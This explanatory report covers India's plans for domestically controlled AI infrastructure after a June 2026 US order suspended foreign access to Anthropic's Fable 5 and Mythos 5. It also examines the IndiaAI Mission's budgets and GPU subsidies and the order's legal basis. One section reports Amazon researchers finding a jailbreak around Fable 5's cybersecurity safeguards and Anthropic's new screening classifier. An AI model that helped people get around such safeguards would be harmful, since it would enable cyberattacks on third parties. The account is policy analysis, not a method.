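# India's plan for domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the US restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026

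## India's AI programme and its foreign suppliers before June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to stop foreign nationals using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to block only some customers, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Within days newspapers reported that the Indian government was drafting a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure and had asked its policy body, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps.

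By June 2026, India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, was a little over two years into a five-year plan. Private companies had signed up to offer tens of thousands of AI chips through it at a subsidised price, but the government had spent only a small part of the programme's budget. Indian users still got the most capable models from foreign suppliers.

### Terms and units

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, among the most capable general AI models available at the time. Both ran on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 for general use with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to approved partners with some of those safeguards lifted. "Foundation model" is a wider term for any large model trained on broad data that people use to build many applications. A foundation model for Indian languages, for example, may be far less capable than a frontier model.

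Training a model means running it over large amounts of data to set its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both mostly run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once.

Whether a developer can cut off a user depends on how the user gets access to the model. With API access, the model runs on computers belonging to its owner or a cloud company, and the user sends requests over the internet, so the owner can end access at any time. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot cut off that use, though the user still needs the chips.

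Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run or keep using without another government's permission. People differ on how much this requires. Indian official papers use "sovereign" for both language models trained on privately owned chips and a planned cluster of 3,000 GPUs that they list separately from the private supply.

Indian budgets use the units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). The Mission's approved cost of Rs 10,371.92 crore is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.3 billion according to *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025).

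### Who decides and who pays

The Cabinet, which the prime minister chairs, approves national programmes and their total cost. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the IndiaAI Mission. According to the Cabinet's announcement on Prime Minister Narendra Modi's site, narendramodi.in, the daily work is assigned to IndiaAI, a unit of the Digital India Corporation, which is under the ministry.

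Cabinet approval caps what a scheme can spend, but the Finance Ministry decides how much it receives in each year's budget. In the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a parliamentary review of MeitY's budget, MeitY explains that the Finance Ministry bases each allocation on past spending, existing commitments and the approved outlay. A scheme that spends slowly one year is therefore likely to get less the next.

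NITI Aayog is the government's think tank and does not run programmes of this kind. It wrote India's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, and the committee's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) traces AI's status as a national priority to that document. In October 2025, NITI Aayog published a plan for using AI to help India's 490 million informal workers. When the government turned to it in June 2026, it knew the subject and could recommend a strategy, but could not approve or fund one.

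### The design of the IndiaAI Mission

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024. Independence from foreign technology was one of its original aims. According to the announcement on narendramodi.in, the Mission would build domestic capacity to secure India's "tech sovereignty", create jobs and bring social benefits. The Mission has seven parts, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology the five-year outlay for each.

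| Part | What it pays for | Outlay (Rs crore) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised GPUs and a marketplace for AI services | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups at all stages | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems put forward by ministries and states | 689.05 | 6.6% |
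| Datasets Platform | Public data in a form that AI developers can use | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Compute takes the largest share of the budget, and the government reports the most progress there. Progress elsewhere is uneven. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) reports that just over 200 students had received fellowships by July 2025, against a target of 13,500, and that 31 of a planned 570 teaching labs had opened. The start-up financing part, with nearly Rs 2,000 crore and a target of 1,050 start-ups, had one scheme to report, which helped ten companies expand into Europe. The data platform, AIKosh, did better, with 7,541 datasets by February 2026. More than 500 teams proposed foundation models, and the government had picked twelve by the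 end of 2025. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the total had reached twenty by August 2026.

Critics objected to this balance well before the US order. Suri argued in February 2025 that India was concentrating on chips and language models while neglecting talent, data and research, without which the chips would not produce competitive AI. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and that GPUs wear out or become outdated within a few years, whereas nobody else will pay to collect data in India's many languages. It is fair to ask whether a subsidy funds something that would not happen without it. But Sahdev also writes that the Mission has bought a great many GPUs, when for the most part it has not bought them.

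### How the GPU scheme works

Private companies own the chips. They bid to supply GPU time, and MeitY adds the successful bidders to a panel of approved providers. The lowest bid for each type of chip, known as the L1 price, sets the rate. Start-ups, researchers, students and government bodies apply for GPU time through an online portal. If IndiaAI approves a project, the user runs it on a provider's machines and the government pays part of the bill.

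Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Jio Platforms (part of the Reliance group), Tata Communications, and the data-centre companies Yotta and E2E Networks among the 14 winning bidders. Ten companies were selected in the first round, with a combined 18,693 GPUs, and four more in the second.

The Cabinet had asked for at least 10,000 GPUs, and the total rose quickly. In 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that providers had brought in 34,381, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. By the end of that year the official figure was 38,000. At an international AI summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks", and the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI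 Moment* (2026) already gave a figure of more than 58,000. Five weeks later the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told the Lok Sabha that the number was still "more than 38 thousand", according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

Users pay Rs 65 per GPU per hour, an average across very different chips, which the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) describes as nearly a third of the global average cost. Business Standard reports that the lowest bids averaged about Rs 115 an hour after three rounds, with Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models, at around Rs 140. The personal site veda.ng, which reviewed the parliamentary replies on the Mission, argues that Rs 65 is the price of entry-level chips and that nobody gets an H100 for it.

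The site is right about the H100, but the official average is still credible. The government covers about 40% of a user's bill, according to an *Economic Times* report that veda.ng cites. That reduces Rs 115 to Rs 69, and the price of an H100 to about Rs 84. A team training a large model therefore pays more than the advertised price, but much less than the provider charges.

Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that builds language models, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months under one award. They cost Rs 246.71 crore, of which the government's share was 40%, or Rs 98.68 crore. The total is about Rs 137 per GPU per hour, close to the H100 bids. These terms come from press reports, not from Parliament, but the numbers are consistent with one another. The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* describes convertible instruments that would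 turn the subsidy into a small government shareholding.

### How much of the capacity was in use

Many of the GPUs on the panel may be idle. The *Economic Times*, quoting a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, reported that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, that IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and that users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. These figures come indirectly, through veda.ng, and MeitY has not published them. They are consistent with a senior official's statement to *Business Standard* in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." By then, the government had agreed to providers' request to sell their spare capacity to customers abroad.

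Official project counts also suggest, though less clearly, that most of the demand came from a few companies training large models. The government had approved 190 projects by late March 2026, of which 78 belonged to government bodies, 46 to start-ups and small businesses, and 27 to researchers. ANI reports that by August there were 237, with 93.18 lakh GPU hours between them. That would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. The figure probably leaves out the big awards to model builders, since Sarvam's six months alone would come to almost 180 lakh hours.

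When the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology questioned MeitY on 24 February 2026, members asked why the ministry was late in procuring the promised 10,000 GPUs, even though the government had advertised 38,000 two weeks earlier. They may have meant chips that the state would own. The ministry's targets included a government cluster of 3,000 "sovereign" GPUs, in addition to those offered by cloud companies.

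### The promise and the money

Indian budget papers give up to three figures for each scheme each year: the budget estimate, made before the financial year starts in April; the revised estimate, made partway through the year; and the actual, which is what the government spent. India Budget's *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2025-2026* gives the 2024-25 estimates, and the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology gives the full series.

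| Financial year | MeitY asked for | Budget | Revised | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026-27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

*All figures in Rs crore.*

In its first full year, the Mission spent Rs 19.24 crore, about 3.5% of that year's original budget. The next year's budget was nearly four times as large, but the Finance Ministry cut it by more than half before the year ended. For 2026-27, MeitY again asked for Rs 2,000 crore and got Rs 1,000 crore.

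The actual figure for the first year, the revised figure for the second and the budget for the third add up to Rs 1,819.24 crore, or about 17.5% of the five-year outlay. That total is generous because it assumes that MeitY spent all of its revised 2025-26 allocation of Rs 800 crore and would spend all of its 2026-27 budget. To spend the Rs 800 crore, it would have had to spend more than twice as much between January and March 2026 as in the previous nine months. Even if the Mission spent the full total by March 2027, it would still have about Rs 8,550 crore to spend in its last two years, or over Rs 4,000 crore a year, although the skills component, which includes fellowships, has eight years of funding.

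MeitY told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that IndiaAI had received a total of Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the outlay. Unlike the previous figure, this one counts money received, some of which IndiaAI may not yet have spent. In August 2026, veda.ng, which reports the reply, still listed any later receipts as unverified.

The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, writes that the Mission has "disbursed" over Rs 1,100 crore in compute subsidies, more than 85% of it to teams building Indian generative models. The Mission's total recorded spending to the end of 2025 was Rs 276.10 crore, so the larger figure must be money the government had promised but not yet paid. Even so, the 85% share is further evidence that a handful of model builders account for most of the demand.

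MeitY attributed the low spending to an early period spent setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and said that work had recently sped up. The Finance Ministry cut the 2025-26 funding because so little had been spent in the first half of the year. Both explanations are plausible for a new programme, but the design of the GPU scheme is probably a more important reason. The government pays only when an approved user runs a job, so it can add 38,000 GPUs to the panel at almost no cost to itself. At the average bid and a 40% subsidy, running 7,418 GPUs all year would cost it around Rs 300 crore. Running all 38,000 advertised GPUs all year would cost about Rs 1,530 crore, one and a half times the 2026-27 budget for the whole Mission.

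Whether the smaller budget was a retreat depends on the comparison. Ankush Sabharwal, who heads the Indian AI company CoRover, said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* that it was not, because only about Rs 800 crore of the previous year's Rs 2,000 crore had been spent. The Rs 800 crore was the revised estimate, which Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, also uses in place of actual spending when finding that the Mission has used less than half its budget each year. Actual spending was very likely lower, which would support Sabharwal's argument by making the new Rs 1,000 crore an even bigger increase. But the new budget was only half what MeitY had requested. It was also in line with the government's annual Economic Survey, which had just warned against scaling up AI without a clear economic purpose.

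In March 2026, three months before the US order, the parliamentary committee also recorded "concerns about the development of a sovereign AI model". It listed the high price of hardware, delays in global supply chains, and data centres' use of power and water as problems for the Mission, and asked MeitY to consult more widely.

### Indian use of American models and chips

According to the Takshashila Institution, most of the Indian models the Mission funds are meant to help citizens use public services in their own languages, by text or speech, and the most advanced reasoning still comes from American and Chinese laboratories. The Mission was not building a replacement for Claude, so Indian companies that wanted a frontier model for programming or complex office work had to get it from abroad.

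Anthropic was seeking business in India. It appointed a managing director for the country in January 2026 and a head of policy in April, and opened an office in Bengaluru, its second in Asia after Tokyo (Lakshmi T, *Explained*, 2026). Three measures of Indian use are often cited, and each counts something different.

Anthropic has called India the second-largest market for Claude.ai, its chat service. This ranking is by use and does not show how far India is behind the United States or how much Indian customers pay. It also excludes companies that build Claude into their own software through the API.

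Lakshmi T puts India's share of Anthropic's "customer base, as of 2025" at 5.8%, but gives no source and doesn't say whether a customer is a person, a paying company or an account. India could still rank second with that share if American use is far ahead and the rest is spread thinly across other countries. India's share of revenue may differ from its share of customers. The figure also describes Anthropic's dependence on India better than India's dependence on Anthropic, because a country could supply 6% of a company's customers while its software industry relied on that company for much of its work.

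The agreement to give Claude to 50,000 staff at Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, comes closer to showing dependence. The figure measures planned access rather than daily use. But these employees write and maintain software for clients, so losing the model could delay work the company has contracted to deliver. No comparable figure covers the whole economy. Lakshmi T notes that many firms in regulated industries such as banking had so far tested Claude only on a small scale.

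Rules on where data may go held back some of those firms. India's central bank, for instance, requires payment data to stay in the country. By August 2026 Anthropic was processing Indian requests inside India, on computers rented from Amazon's cloud business. This deals with the storage rules but would not protect Indian users from an order like the one in June, because the model and the computers still belong to American companies.

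The hardware was foreign as well. Of the first 18,693 GPUs on the Mission's panel, 12,896 were Nvidia H100s and 1,480 were Nvidia H200s, so a single American company designed more than three quarters of them. The other makers whose chips the bidders offered were Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard. Prasada acknowledged in a reply to the Lok Sabha in March 2026 that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". That country is Taiwan, as Suri had pointed out a year earlier when discussing the risk of a Chinese invasion.

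Foreign companies were also putting far more money into Indian data centres than the Mission was. Google was planning to spend $15 billion, more than eleven times the Mission's five-year outlay, on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Amazon was investing $8.3 billion in Maharashtra. The government encouraged this investment in its 2026-27 budget, which offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell from Indian data centres. Menon notes that to qualify, the companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

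## The US order of 12 June 2026 and its withdrawal

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The partners approved to use Mythos 5 belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to its Mythos models for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June (2:51am Saturday in India), Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an order to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. According to *License to model* (2026), a review of the episode by the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It disabled both models for all its customers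 that night.

Bloomberg obtained the letter a few days later. According to its report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the central demand was that Anthropic apply for a licence, until further notice, before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

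Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked almost daily. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Indian users had had access to Fable 5 for less than four days before the order, then lost it for about eighteen days.

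### How one letter imposed a licence requirement

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it applies through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can publish a rule that binds every exporter. It can also act faster by sending one company a private “is informed” letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. No previous letter had come close to covering every foreigner in the world.

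Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), requires the Commerce Secretary to control the export of emerging technologies that the government has identified as essential to national security. The text on GovInfo also allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which is the statutory basis for acting by letter.

The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22 (*Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers*), is meant to keep American goods and technology away from certain countries' military intelligence services. Under it, BIS can require a licence from an individual company if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a service, directly or through someone else. The regulation names agencies in ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not India. BIS reviews applications for these licences with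 a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little hope of getting one.

A licence requirement applies only to exports. The Act defines an export as either sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export" because the regulations treat it as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter used both definitions, so it applied to a programmer in Bengaluru and to an Indian programmer working in Seattle.

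### Who counted as foreign

Accounts differ on whether the order covered US permanent residents. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", and HSF Kramer wrote that the company could not restrict Fable 5 to "only US citizens", which would shut out permanent residents.

The order did not cover every foreign national in the US. The letter uses the legal term "foreign person", which U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) defines to exclude citizens, lawful permanent residents and some protected groups, such as refugees. The confusion probably arises because people often use "foreign national" to mean the same thing, as Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to export rules, notes. An Indian engineer in California was therefore exempt with a green card but covered on a temporary work visa. Companies also count as persons, so a firm incorporated only in India was a foreign person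 regardless of its staff's nationality. Because the letter covered "any destination worldwide", it also appears to have applied to American citizens using the models from abroad.

None of these distinctions had any effect at the time, because Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address does not show a customer's nationality, and one corporate account may serve staff from a dozen countries. API access makes checking harder still. Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that businesses had built the models into internal tools and automated systems, where foreign staff could use them indirectly. The letter included criminal penalties and Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, so a complete shutdown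 was the only safe way to comply.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can sort its users by nationality, it could obey a similar order in the future by disconnecting foreigners and leaving Americans online. That would be worse for India, since American customers would have much less reason to press for the order's withdrawal.

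### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. The public learned the government's reasons from officials and advisers, whose accounts differ in some details.

The first came from an unnamed administration official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). According to the official, another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. The administration sent the letter after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official expected the models to stay locked for a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences.

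David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had previously run the White House's AI policy, gave a fuller account the next day, which Fortune reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the problem and that Amodei had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, so the government had reluctantly acted. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computers. Its researchers had reported a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* who said that the company had lost the government's trust because of its response.

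Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported that the White House had learned of possible Chinese access to Mythos. One risk was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Semafor did not know which organisation had gained access or how. It later reported that the US thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. This report is thinly sourced, but doubts about the partners would explain why they lost access to Mythos 5 better than the Amazon finding does. That finding concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from approved partners because it already had some safeguards lifted.

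Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. On 12 June it said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal method of defeating Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, and that government recalls over findings like this one would stop every new release in the industry.

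After more than two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported test results to support this. Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found all the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government has published no evidence against them, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in the report as not cutting-edge. If a Chinese model could find the same flaws, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did little to stop people in China from finding them.

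Anthropic very likely had the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak, but the government's broader fear is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. When a large cloud company reports a flaw in those safeguards, officials have some reason to act before they know how serious it is. They had much less reason to leave the model off for eighteen days once several weaker models had produced the same results, though it is unclear how early in that period officials had seen the tests.

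### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, while its weights (the model's parameters) stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of technology is a considerable stretch. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

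Commerce could answer that access to a model is nearly as good as possession, because distillation lets users copy much of the model through its answers. The essay persuasively compares this to object code, the machine-readable form in which customers receive ordinary software. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same logic, the risk of distillation should not make access to a model count as a release.

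Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal basis plausible. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- The weights are the easiest to defend, because they are plainly technology. But they do not leave Anthropic's servers when someone uses the API, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including researchers it might need to fix the safeguards.
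- Some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers. Blocking every answer to every foreigner requires the further claim that Anthropic's filters do not work.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually cut off, and it has the weakest support. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. The House evidently thought that existing law did not already reach it.

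*Harvard Law Review* adds that the letter named the models but did not mention particular answers, which makes it hard to defend the letter using the second theory.

The objection may be weaker for India than for most places, because Anthropic had begun processing Indian requests inside the country by August 2026. Running a model there requires copying its weights out of the United States, which looks like an ordinary export whether or not exchanging prompts and answers counts as one. Local processing could therefore give the US government a stronger legal basis for restricting the service.

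Critics also object to the use of a rule about military intelligence. The rule defines a military-intelligence end use as work on weapons and related military items in support of a listed country's intelligence service. Lutnick's letter did not identify any such use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and almost none of the people it cut off were involved in one. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis for his letter. In U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had held the consultation that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, and whether other developers would receive similar letters.

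The best defence of the order's scope is that the rule refers to "diversion", meaning BIS may act when an item could reach a military intelligence service through someone else. The later letter clearing Mythos 5 also refers to "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If Anthropic cannot tell who its users are, a Chinese officer might be using an account in any country. But the same reasoning would support a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service with a military use.

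No court has ruled on whether Commerce could impose the controls, so the department can still claim that power after withdrawing them. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic never challenged the order in court.

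### Whether the order was justified

Critics of the order tended to accept that a government needs some way to stop a dangerous model. On 10 June, two days before the letter arrived, Amodei himself had called in an essay for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic objected that this power should come from a law with clear standards, but no such law existed. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. Just Security's legal analysis concedes that without broader legislation, Commerce may have had no tool except private letters to individual companies.

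Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a genuine cybersecurity concern and that allies should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. The facts mostly fit this reading. The order treated all foreigners alike, and the government negotiated from the first days and withdrew the order within three weeks. But the government's motive offers little reassurance to a company in Mumbai that needs to know whether its software will work next month.

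Others thought the order damaged American interests. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that barring all foreign use of the best American models defeated the purpose of the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, objected that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, pointed out that the same bureau was allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China.

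Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of Claude, and the two were still in court. Sacks denied any connection, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The available evidence cannot settle whether the dispute influenced the order. Two weeks later, however, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, which suggests that concern about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic.

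### The terms of the reversal

Lutnick's clearance of 26 June covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. An Indian citizen working for one of those organisations could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 was still unavailable to everybody.

The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,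 2026).

Anthropic also publicly committed to giving the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, setting aside computing power for official testing, and sharing what it learned about jailbreaks. For Fable 5, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the method Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which then go to the older Opus 4.8.

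The withdrawal roughly restored the pre-order position for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5, so *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) is only partly right to describe the result as a return to that position. In early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing. After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations that the government had approved four days earlier. It was still "coordinating" with officials over its other partners, American and foreign. Lifting the export controls ended the formal restriction but left the US government with considerable influence over who got the model.

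### What Indian users lost and kept

Indian users lost access to Fable 5 but kept Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. These included Opus 4.8, which predated Fable 5 and could do most of the same everyday work. Indian users could also turn to rival models such as GPT-5.5. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 made no practical difference to organisations in India, because Project Glasswing had never included them.

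How much a company suffered depended on how quickly it had adopted the new model. A business still using an older version of Claude would have noticed nothing. A business whose software automatically switched to the newest version had to redirect it, and Greenberg Traurig warned that even a move to another Claude model might require fresh checks on contracts and data rules. In the worst case, Legion told the court in its lawsuit that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence. This claim deserves some scepticism, since Legion was the plaintiff and the model had been on sale for only three days. For most Indian firms, including the big IT services companies whose staff use Claude, the more serious lesson was that their supplier could lose the right to serve them overnight, for reasons that neither they nor the supplier had been told.

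### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the lack of a standing rule

Indian users also had to wait for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos 5 clearance, OpenAI released the model to a short list of partners approved by the US government. The company had planned a wider release but held back at the administration's request, promising broader access within weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

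OpenAI agreed to this limit at the government's request, and no export order behind it has been reported. For a customer in India, the result was much the same as a licence requirement, but there was no letter to read and no regulation or decision to challenge in court. For the last days of June, the legal order on Anthropic and the request to OpenAI put both companies' newest models out of reach.

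The United States does not appear to have adopted a standing rule on foreign access to AI models since then. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the export control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. The department's next major AI export rule, issued on 16 November 2026, restricts the sale of chips to data centres abroad. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions no provision in it on who may use a model. An Indian company choosing a supplier in December 2026 had no published test for when the US government might withdraw access to a model, and no American court ruling on whether it could legally do so.

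## The plan the Indian government began drafting in June 2026

### What the newspapers reported

In mid-June, while Fable 5 was still offline, *The Economic Times* reported that the Indian government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. The story, by Yogima Seth Sharma, relies on an unnamed senior official. It says the strategy would combine fiscal incentives with policy measures, and that its aims included wider use of AI in government and a skilled workforce.

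According to the Free Press Journal's rewrite of the story, the government wanted India to be able to develop and deploy AI independently, using its own infrastructure and workers. It had asked NITI Aayog to identify gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them. The government would then either widen the IndiaAI Mission or start a new initiative. It also wanted more data centres in India so that processing would stay in the country.

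Planning was at an early stage. The rewrite mentions no budget, deadline, target for chips or ministry in charge. "Fiscal incentives" could mean anything from tax relief to direct subsidy, and their effect would be very different if they were reserved for Indian owners. The government had already offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, a fiscal incentive for data centres in India that leaves American companies in charge of them.

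Expanding the Mission would probably be faster than creating a new programme. The Mission already has Cabinet approval and staff, and by February 2026 it had received only about 4% of its five-year outlay. The government could therefore fund much more work without raising the total, provided the Finance Ministry released the money each year. However, the Mission's GPU scheme mostly pays for time on privately owned chips. A new programme could define control differently, but it would need its own approval and budget before it could spend anything.

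Free Press Journal places the extra data centres in "the next phase of the mission", which suggests that the official expected the Mission to grow. But the article is a rewrite and also leaves the choice open, so this inference may read too much into its wording.

### How closely the plan is tied to the US order

The Free Press Journal article begins by stating, in the newspaper's own voice, that the American ban "has prompted" the government to think of building indigenous infrastructure. It attributes a narrower claim to *The Economic Times*, that the strategy was meant to reduce the impact of any future restrictions on access to frontier technology. The government could have had that aim without having started work because of the ban.

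The first two aims in the original story, more government use of AI and more trained engineers, have even less to do with the US order. A government department can use more AI by buying American models, which would leave it more exposed to US restrictions. Training more engineers would help India build alternatives, but only over several years.

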